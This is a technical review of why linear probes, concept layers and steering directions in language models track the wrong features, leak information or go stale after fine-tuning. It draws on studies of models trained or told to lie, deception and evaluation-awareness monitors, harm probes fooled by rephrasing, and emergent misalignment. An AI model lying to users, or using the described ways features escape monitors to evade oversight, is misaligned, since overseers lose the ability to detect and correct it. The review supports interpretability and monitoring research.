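Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this game on real language models. The system prompt gives the value of an "access flag", and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. If the model answered with a plain 0 or 1, a probe might only detect the digit the model is about to write. Each prompt therefore contains a randomised codebook, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so the letter does not predict the answer across trials.

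Some models learned from rewards to lie to rivals, and others were told to. Jayabahu trained logistic probes to predict the true bit from the activation just before the answer, using either ally trials alone or both ally and rival trials. The table gives each probe's AUROC on new rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
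|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two candidate labels on the training data "perfect aliasing".

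In the reward-trained Gemma, the probes fitted on allies worked well in early layers and began to fail around layers 24 to 26 of 42. This fits the two-number example if later layers represent the model's upcoming answer more strongly than the truth.

The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. These probes could also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version, where the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe for Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version. The truth direction also had little control over the reward-trained Gemma. Adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

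Testing on more ally trials would not have exposed the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to lie. For one wording, a probe fitted on that wording and a probe fitted on a reference wording were both perfect on held-out ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

Jayabahu also tried, without success, to explain when an ambiguous probe follows the prescribed answer. In Llama, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to lie, which suggested that training hides the truth but instructions do not. However, the instructed model also lied less reliably. In eight pairs from other model families, where the trained and instructed models behaved alike, the AUROC was 0.000 for both. The rate of lying did not explain the results either.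 The probe had an AUROC of 0.970 on an instructed Mistral model that lied to rivals every time, though this model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. Confidence also failed to explain the results, since Mistral had higher confidence in its answers than a Llama model whose probe failed.

### Correct answers or probable answers?

Researchers often fit directions for correctness to labels on a model's own answers. These labels also tend to match the answers' probability, because correct answers are usually the ones the model is most likely to give. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups all the responses that lead to the same answer into an "answer basin", whose mass is their total probability. If a model would answer a question with 12 in 60% of attempts and with 14 in 25%, the two answers have masses of 60% and 25%. The hypothesis is that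 directions for correctness, safety and social bias follow mass.

To separate mass from correctness, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of answers to the same question, always labeling the correct one as positive. The correct answer had more mass in aligned training, and the wrong answer had more in conflict training. They then used each probe to choose answers to the same new questions. Their baseline was to choose the answer whose words had the highest average log probability. Aligned probes beat this baseline in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, and conflict probes fell below it in all 12.

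Correctness labels were unnecessary for choosing correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained other probes on pairs of wrong answers, using the more probable answer in each pair as the positive example. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes chose the correct answer to 78.0% of four-choice science questions, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

Steering also depended on mass. A vector computed from correct minus wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever answer already had more mass, even when that answer was wrong.

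These experiments show that a direction fitted to correctness labels can fail to track correctness. They are weaker evidence for the paper's subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts". A model presumably assigns an answer high probability partly because it represents that answer as correct. In the conflict cases that representation is probably wrong, so a direction for what the model represents as correct would reverse in the same way.

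The reversal was also incomplete when models solved maths problems in their own words. After conflict training, a probe still selected a correct response to 70.7% of 188 problems, compared with 78.7% after aligned training. A probe that only selected improbable answers should do much worse, although a random choice would also often be correct. In another comparison on these problems, the conflict probe for Gemma-3-4B beat the baseline. Most of the other experiments used fixed answer options, so it is unclear how far the account extends to open-ended text.

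In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked the model in a separate prompt whether its answer was correct. Lu then took the difference in means between correct and wrong answers and tested this direction on answers that the model had misjudged. A correctness direction should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. When Lu fitted the direction on maths and tested it on film questions, or the reverse, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87.

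Lu also fitted separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred better between subjects, even after Lu controlled for the probability and length of each response. Probability may therefore not fully explain this result. The control does not rule out the answer-basin account, though, because the probability of one response is not the total probability of its answer.

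Other results suggest that correctness labels capture something beyond confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with the model's stated confidence on the half of the items where the model is most confident. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and the probes' AUROC on them was higher than that of stated confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes failed to separate correct from incorrect answers when trained to predict the model's uncertainty, but succeeded when trained on correctness labels. Some of the extra signal may come from how the wrong answers in these datasets are worded.

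### Spurious correlates

The competing feature is often something that tends to appear alongside the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this in the image classifier ResNet50, using 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples.

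The second probe for "horse" therefore learned from positive examples that contained no horses. On average, such probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Visualisations showed the car probe responding to roads and vegetation, and the building probe to the upper corners of images, possibly detecting sky. Some similarity between the two directions was inevitable, because the first probe selected the training images for the second. The results also come from images, where an object's background is an obvious shortcut.

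Text has comparable shortcuts, such as phrasing and vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% too. When they trained a probe for Llama-3.1-70B on one set of harmful prompts, it recognised only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in two other sets. These figures use a fixed threshold, so some of the drop may come from a shift in the probe's scores rather than a weaker ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

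The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. Rephrasing the same harmless content raised this to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

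*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Its probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But on an independent set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Coarse labels, machine annotators and ambiguous names

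Labels that apply to a whole passage favour features that are present throughout it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tokens in legal passages are about law, which adds the vector a to their activations. Legal passages are also slightly more formal, which adds 0.2f to every token. If every token gets the label of its passage, the difference in means is

d = 0.1a + 0.2f

The direction then contains twice as much formality as law, although the passages differ only slightly in formality. If the passages were equally formal, the coarse labels would shorten d but leave it pointing along a.

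Coarse labels need not do much harm. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token received the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, though finer labels produced better filters for training data.

The problem is harder when the feature changes partway through a text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe trained on 144,000 reasoning traces, in which every step has the label of the final answer. If that answer is wrong, even the sound steps before the first mistake are labeled "incorrect". Answers that the automatic grader could not parse also count as incorrect, so the probe may learn to detect unusual formatting.

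Multiple-instance learning avoids copying the label to every token. The probe in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token of a statement and uses the highest score as the statement's score. Steerling and Fraser use a similar idea in their pooled losses, Steerling for chunk labels and Fraser for whole-line labels.

Machine annotators can add errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), bird classifiers reached 74.3% accuracy when trained on experts' concept labels and 68.5% when trained on ChatGPT's. Systematic errors can turn a direction towards another feature, while random errors mostly weaken it. If an annotator marks every text containing "court" as legal, including articles on tennis, a probe can learn that rule perfectly and will then pass a test that uses the same annotator's labels.

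A feature's name can have two meanings. "Lying" can mean that the model intends to deceive or that its statement is false. Jayabahu points out that researchers train some deception probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, each followed by a response the researchers wrote. If the same statement follows both instructions, the labels don't indicate whether it is false, so even a probe that predicts the labels perfectly may detect only the instruction.

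When the model writes its own response, and the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the labels for "deceptive instruction" and "false answer" agree at the rate

½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

For Gemma-2-9B with five wordings of the instructions, these rates were about 11% and 87%, so the labels agreed on 88% of trials. If a model always followed its instructions, the two labels would be identical.

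### Features that need more than one direction

Even with perfect labels, one direction cannot represent a feature that takes up several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if knowing a place's latitude didn't help predict its longitude. The circular representation of weekdays in language models is probably irreducible, and interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

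Suppose the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, and a probe used Monday's direction. The scores would be 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The probe would detect Monday well but could not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Two directions are enough to tell all seven days apart.

Even when weekday activations form a circle, the points between days may not represent the times between them. Engels and colleagues reported that times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the seven days behave more like separate states. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring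 days, and an unrelated phrase such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

A property with only two labels can also need more than one direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate directions for "true" and "false" and finds that they are not opposites. Together they span two dimensions, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

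### Contrast sets, mixed contexts and shifted tests

A contrast set keeps other properties fixed while the named feature changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses one to find a direction that distinguishes prompts that look like tests of the model from prompts that look like ordinary use. The set contains 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic, which rules out those properties as explanations. But the test prompts explicitly refer to a benchmark or test, so the direction might still track such words.

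Another approach is to mix contexts so that the competing feature varies independently of the label. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) adds the two missing combinations: tests in a conversational format and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), standard probes mainly tracked format, but training that separated format from context recovered a genuine signal for context.

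Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, apply this idea to correctness. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train a probe to detect whether the word fits the facts. Correct and wrong answers get both labels equally often, so the length or style of an answer alone cannot predict the label. They train small neural networks as probes on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and compare them with probes trained on ordinary correctness labels. The table gives the AUROC with ordinary labels, then with balanced ones.

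| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new dataset) | PopQA (new dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

Balanced labels improved the results in five of the six tests on new datasets. It is less certain that removing shortcuts caused the improvement, partly because the two kinds of probe also used different token positions. A neural network can also combine two clues, such as an answer's length and the word "True" or "False". If 70% of long answers are wrong, the network can predict that "False" fits every long answer and "True" fits none, and be right for 70% of long answers without representing correctness.

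Bhandari and colleagues also found that linear probes did worse than neural networks on TriviaQA, by 0.05 to 0.10, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. The balanced labels may explain some of this gap. They depend on whether the added word matches the answer's correctness, which no weighted sum of the two properties can compute. A linear probe therefore succeeds only if the model has already computed the match.

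Testing on shifted data, such as the rewritten harmful prompts, can show that a direction tracks the wrong feature. This requires no change to the training, but the test labels must also be reliable. On PopQA, for example, models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic grader marked this as wrong.

All of these remedies require someone to suspect the competing feature and find examples where it doesn't match the named one. Covering every combination of a yes-or-no label and one suspected yes-or-no feature takes four groups of examples, and each further feature doubles that number. The most useful examples for a deception monitor are labelled lies from the model itself, but Jayabahu points out that developers may not have any until they have caught the model lying.

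## When a direction carries more than its name, or the feature is also stored elsewhere

Even when the labels fit only the intended feature, supervision can fail in two ways. The direction can also encode other information, as happens with leakage in concept layers, or the model can store a second copy of the feature outside that direction.

### A sport score that reveals gender

Suppose a concept layer scores texts for sport. It gives 0.9 to sports articles by men, 0.7 to sports articles by women, and 0.1 to everything else. Half of the texts are about sport, and men wrote half of the sports articles and half of the other texts. A threshold of 0.5 detects sport perfectly, so the AUROC is 1. But the score also reveals the author's gender for every sports article, which the label "sport" does not.

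Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Before we know the label or the score, the uncertainty about gender is 1 bit. Knowing the label doesn't reduce it, so I(label; gender) = 0. Knowing the score removes it for half of the texts, so I(score; gender) = 0.5 bits.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes as

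task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, Cᵢ is its label, Cⱼ is the label of another concept, and Y is what the model has to predict. The sport score has inter-concept leakage if gender is another concept on the list. It has task leakage if the model has to predict whether the next word for the author is "he" or "she". Correlations between labels don't count as leakage. If men wrote most sports articles, the sport label would already carry some information about gender, and only the score's additional information about gender would be leakage.

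### Why training produces leakage

Suppose the next layer makes the logit for "he" exceed the logit for "she" by 20 × score − 16. The difference is +2 for sports articles by men and −2 for those by women, so the correct pronoun gets a probability of 88%, compared with 50% from the label alone. The prediction loss on these pronouns falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

The concept loss barely penalizes this. If both kinds of sports article had a score of 0.8, the loss would be −log 0.8 = 0.223. With scores of 0.9 and 0.7, it averages 0.231. The model therefore lowers the other loss by 0.57 while raising the concept loss by 0.008. Further training may push both scores towards 1, but scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would still distinguish the two kinds of article just as well.

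Changing the score reveals the leak. Setting the sport score to 1 for an article by a woman gives 20 − 16 = 4, and the model then predicts "he" with 98% probability.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual concept loss only requires a value to predict its concept, so a value that encoded the entire input would also satisfy it. They also found that ordinary concept models keep information that is irrelevant to the task. On two image datasets, the concept values removed 7% and 21% of the uncertainty about irrelevant properties. Leakage therefore comes not only from the prediction loss but also from networks failing to discard information that nothing penalises.

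Parisini and colleagues found that leakage increased when the model passed on each concept as an unbounded number instead of a probability. Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the output layer was too simple for the task. Raising the weight of the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high weights interfered with learning the task.

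A language model always meets at least one of these conditions, because its list of concepts is never complete. Its output layer is also usually linear, which may be too simple when the right word depends on a combination of concepts. A probe on a frozen model, however, is not trained on the prediction loss, so any extra content in its direction comes from the labels and from how features overlap in the activations.

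### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the two inequalities into scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] ÷ H(Y))

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. For the pronoun task, the sport score has a CTL of (0.5 − 0) ÷ 1 = 0.5. The inter-concept leakage (ICL) score similarly measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their labels do.

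Even perfect accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of 3D shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model matched the task accuracy of an output layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

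Another measure, from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, asks what the predicted concepts add once the labels are known:

leakage = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

One can estimate leakage by training a classifier to predict the answer from the labels alone and another to predict it from the labels and the model's values together. If the second does better, the values leak information about the answer that the labels don't contain. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but some were negative, even though true leakage can't be negative.

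Other tests look at behaviour:

- **Use only irrelevant concepts.** Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, predict the answer from the concepts least correlated with it. If the model's values do better than the true labels, they must contain something else.
- **Shuffle the labels.** Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives each training image the concept labels of a random other image, so that the concepts lose their meaning. On a task with 100 classes, a model with binary concepts fell to 1%, which is chance. A "label-free" model, whose concepts are similarity scores from the image-and-text model CLIP, still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the real concepts.
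- **Return the model's own answers.** Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, round each predicted concept to "present" or "absent" and feed it back. In the sport example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become 1. In a model that classified drawings of robots using machine-labelled concepts, this cost 11 points of accuracy on the robots affected, although no concept had changed its answer. Supplying the true concepts cost 15 points.

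The last test is the easiest to apply to a language model because it requires no labels. But it can't distinguish leaked information from the model's legitimate uncertainty about a concept, since rounding removes both.

Some designs leak so much information that the list of concepts barely affects their accuracy. Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, classified species in a dataset of bird photographs about equally well with up to 90% of the concepts removed. The remaining concepts are unlikely to have been enough on their own. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the same dataset, a model designed not to leak reached only 47.6% accuracy with 22 of the 112 concepts.

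### How much of this applies to text?

Nearly all of these measurements come from image classifiers. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and listed the ten most common datasets. Only one of the ten, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts, is text.

Some of the language experiments described earlier show leakage, though not under that name. AlignSAE trains its "university" slot to help predict which university is the answer. The subspace that distributed alignment search found for "entails" also represented the identities of the words. The arithmetic of the sport score applies equally to images and text, so there is good reason to expect leakage whenever a prediction loss can change a continuous concept value. But the image results are a poor guide to how large the leakage will be in a language model with thousands of concepts.

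### Remedies and what they cost

Binary concept values are the most direct remedy, because 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, which removes any extra information carried by the difference. Accuracy falls only slightly when the concepts cover the task well. In Park's comparison, it fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on the bird photographs and from 39.3% to 38.0% on the task with 100 classes.

Papers disagree on whether binary values eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat models with binary values as leak-free by construction, while Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker leakage in them. They may disagree because the models are trained differently. If the prediction loss can still change the concept detector, the detector can encode gender through its mistakes, for example by missing more sports articles by women. In the models that Parisini and colleagues call leak-free, the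 detector and the output layer are also trained separately, so the prediction loss can't change the detector.

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous values but penalise everything in them that the label doesn't determine. For a yes-or-no concept, their information-bottleneck penalty amounts to

(z − target)²

where z is the concept's value and the target is 3 if the label is "present" and −3 if it is "absent". An ordinary concept loss is satisfied with any large positive value for a sports article. This penalty pulls all sports articles towards the same value, which leaves no room for gender. Training also adds random noise to z, which hides small differences.

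They measured how much the concept values revealed about properties missing from the concept list, beyond what the labels revealed. The table gives this as a share of the total uncertainty about those properties. MPI3D contains images of objects with known properties such as size and position, and CIFAR-10 contains ordinary photographs.

| Penalty | Leaked, MPI3D | Task accuracy, MPI3D | Leaked, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
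|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell sharply. The listed concepts are weak predictors of the answer there, so the original 99.9% accuracy must have come mostly from leaked information. On photographs, the penalty removed almost none of the leakage and still lowered accuracy by three points. The penalty therefore seems unlikely to work well on text, which is at least as varied as photographs.

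Ye and Cui's position loss for the flags in Phi-3-Mini has the same form, since it also pulls each flag towards a fixed number. Their flags should therefore leak less than a slot trained only with cross-entropy, such as the one in SCAR, though this remains untested.

CB-LLM applies adversarial removal to its unlabelled layer, and the same method could remove unwanted information from a concept value. To remove gender from the sport score, someone would have to suspect that the score carries gender and have gender labels, whereas the bottleneck penalty needs only the sport labels. Adversarial removal also removes only what the adversary's classifier can detect.

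### Is some leakage necessary?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are almost always incomplete and a model limited to the listed concepts will be inaccurate. With 22 concepts, adding 500 unlabelled values raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 47.6% to 73.3%. The AUROC for concept detection barely changed, going from 0.939 to 0.937.

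Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if one can split the model's representation into a part S, which people change when they correct a concept, and a remainder R. For a single concept C and an input X, the conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; S | R) ≈ I(Y; C)

Sufficiency means that the remainder contains everything useful the concept leaves out. Localization means that the model's usable information about the concept is in S. If the remainder had its own copy of the concept, S would add nothing to the remainder, and the left side would be zero.

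To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value and the remainder is left unchanged. Teacher forcing in Steerling-8B is nearly the same. The model with 500 unlabelled values barely responded to corrections without this loss. Training with the loss let corrections raise its accuracy and made it rely on much the same concepts as the non-leaky model. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each bird species. Without the loss they shared 2.0, while two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5.

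This is a strong argument for letting some unlabelled information reach the output, especially in language models, but a much weaker defence of leakage in the score a monitor uses. Suppose the remainder already reveals the author's gender. The sport score can then reveal it too without violating localization, because the gender information in S adds nothing to what R contains. The definition would therefore allow a score of 0.9 for sports articles by men and 0.7 for those by women. A monitor with its alarm set at 0.8 would flag only the men's articles, even though the score's AUROC is 1.

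The case for steering is better but incomplete. The loss trains the output layer to respond to concept values set by hand, which is what steering needs. But the new values in these experiments were always true of the image, while steering usually sets a value that is false of the text, such as turning on "law" in an article about tennis, so the concept conflicts with the remainder. Accuracy after truthful corrections is also a poor measure of side effects on tone or topic.

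A reasonable compromise is to limit each named value to information about its own feature and put the information these values leave out in a separate channel. Almudévar and colleagues suggest this as future work, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on such a channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts.

### When the feature survives outside its direction

A model that does not use its concepts can have an excellent leakage score. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL, a leakage score, for four designs, and an energy-based model had by far the lowest, at 0.0017. This model predicts the answer directly from the image and uses its concepts only after someone corrects one. Its CTL was low because the information used for the predictions never passed through the concept values. In a test with machine-labelled concepts, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% when the researchers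 corrected at most one concept per robot.

The same can happen within a single activation. Suppose a model writes "about law" into a supervised slot s and also into an unlabelled dimension r, and the later layers score the word "court" as s + 3r. An ordinary legal text, with s = r = 1, gives a score of 4. Ablating the slot lowers the score only to 3, so an observer might conclude that the model hardly uses the concept. An angry message about suing a neighbour might give r = 1 but s = 0, because the labelled examples contained nothing like it. The score would then be 3, and the model would continue with legal language even though a monitor on the slot reads zero.

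As in SCAR, the label loss depends only on s, so it doesn't penalise a copy of the feature stored elsewhere. Most designs supervise only a small share of the available numbers, which leaves plenty of room for a copy. A model fine-tuned after ordinary training will also have represented many of the features somewhere beforehand.

Ye and Cui expected models to drop such copies because they waste space. But if two copies have independent errors of equal size, averaging them halves the error variance, so keeping both can lower the prediction loss. Parisini and colleagues suggest that inter-concept leakage similarly gives the model a backup when it predicts a concept badly.

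A probe can succeed outside the direction without finding a copy of the feature, because it can infer the concept from related features. For example, a text that mentions judges, courts and appeals is probably about law. This partly explains why so much information about programming remained outside its flag in Phi-3-Mini. It also limits how much any penalty should remove, because removing every trace of law from the rest of the activation would also remove the features for judges and courts.

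The training methods described earlier discourage copies in different ways:

| Method | How it discourages a copy | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation (AlignSAE, Steerling-8B) | Penalises linear correlation between named and unlabelled values | Nonlinear copies |
| Adversarial module (CB-LLM) | Trains the unlabelled layer to defeat a classifier | Copies that a linear classifier misses |
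| Dropout on the leftover term (Steerling-8B) | Makes the unlabelled path less reliable | A copy that works most of the time |
| Gradient routing | Blocks learning from chosen data outside the chosen place | What the model learns from unrouted data |
| Training on swaps | Makes the output follow the slot when a copy disagrees | A readable copy that the slot overrides |

Nonlinear copies are easy to construct. Let two unlabelled numbers be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent, with each pair equally common. Neither number is correlated with the concept, and no linear probe can detect the concept from the two together. But their product is always 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a later nonlinear layer could recover the concept perfectly.

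The completeness test has a similar weakness on unfamiliar text. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on robots with six types of feet, then tested it on four new types that matched none of its foot concepts. A probe trained on the new robots' concept vectors classified their feet as pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, because the information was present in a different form. A fresh probe that fails after ablation may therefore miss a copy that the model uses on other kinds of text, so the test should include the unusual texts that the monitor is meant to catch.

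## What happens to a direction when the model is trained further

The tests described so far apply to one set of weights. Developers often keep training a model after finding a useful direction in it, for instance to make it follow instructions or solve coding problems. Further training can change how the model represents a feature and how later layers use that representation, so a direction that passed every test may stop tracking its feature.

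### Three ways a direction can go out of date

Suppose that legal content adds (2, 0) to an activation and that a monitor scores texts with d = (1, 0). Legal texts then score 2 higher than others on average. Further training could change this in several ways:

| Change | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Legal content now adds (1.2, 1.6) | Refit the direction on the same texts and compute its cosine similarity with d (here 0.6) |
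| Shrinkage | Legal content now adds (0.5, 0) | Compare the gap between the two groups' average scores with the spread within each group |
| New content | Formality now adds (1.5, 0) | Score texts in which law and formality vary independently |

A rotated direction can still be useful. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the rotation lowers the monitor's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80, while the shrinkage lowers it to 0.64. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses similar measures for refusal. It tracks how strongly harmful prompts activate the refusal directions, how well the activations align with those directions, and how far the directions move.

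Refitting a probe can be misleading, because the new fit may differ even if the model has not changed. In Jayabahu's deception game, probes refitted for 14 wordings of the instructions had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, although the model's weights were the same. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Researchers should therefore test the old direction as well as a refitted one. If only the refitted direction works, the feature is still readable but the old monitor is out of date.

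### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released intermediate versions. They computed one direction for each of seven categories of harmful prompts, such as violence and privacy violations, by taking the difference in mean activations between that category and harmless prompts, always at layer 15.

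The lengths of the directions changed most at the start of pretraining and soon settled. Later changes were mostly rotations. Directions from the same phase of training were similar, but similarity dropped sharply between phases. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. This shift largely persisted in the final Instruct model. The directions for all seven categories changed almost together, and the average activation for harmless prompts shifted most at the same points. Most of the movement therefore probably reflects a general reorganisation of the activations.

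Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked across pretraining but got worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward separated harmful from harmless prompts in both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained ones. However, this test used the same kinds of prompts as the fitting, and even the untrained model had a very high AUROC on them, evidently because the harmful and harmless prompts contained different words. When Maruyama and Pace used prompts with matched structure, the untrained model's AUROC fell to near chance.

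Steering gives better evidence of when the directions became useful. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest, predictable effects, and directions from any post-training checkpoint worked much better. Pushing towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly every prompt, while pushing the other way lowered refusals only modestly. The researchers steered with directions from six checkpoints, so step 100,000 is a rough estimate.

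### Which directions survive fine-tuning?

Many directions survive later training fairly well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests still work on a distilled model although the direction has moved. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss at positions within the text. They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer, so a monitor at that position may need refitting sooner.

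Results are mixed on whether a direction from the original model can still steer it after further training. Some experiments use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered this to 20.8–24.2%, depending on the method.

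*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating a direction taken from a different fine-tune of the same base model increased it. Sharing a base model therefore does not guarantee that a direction will transfer.

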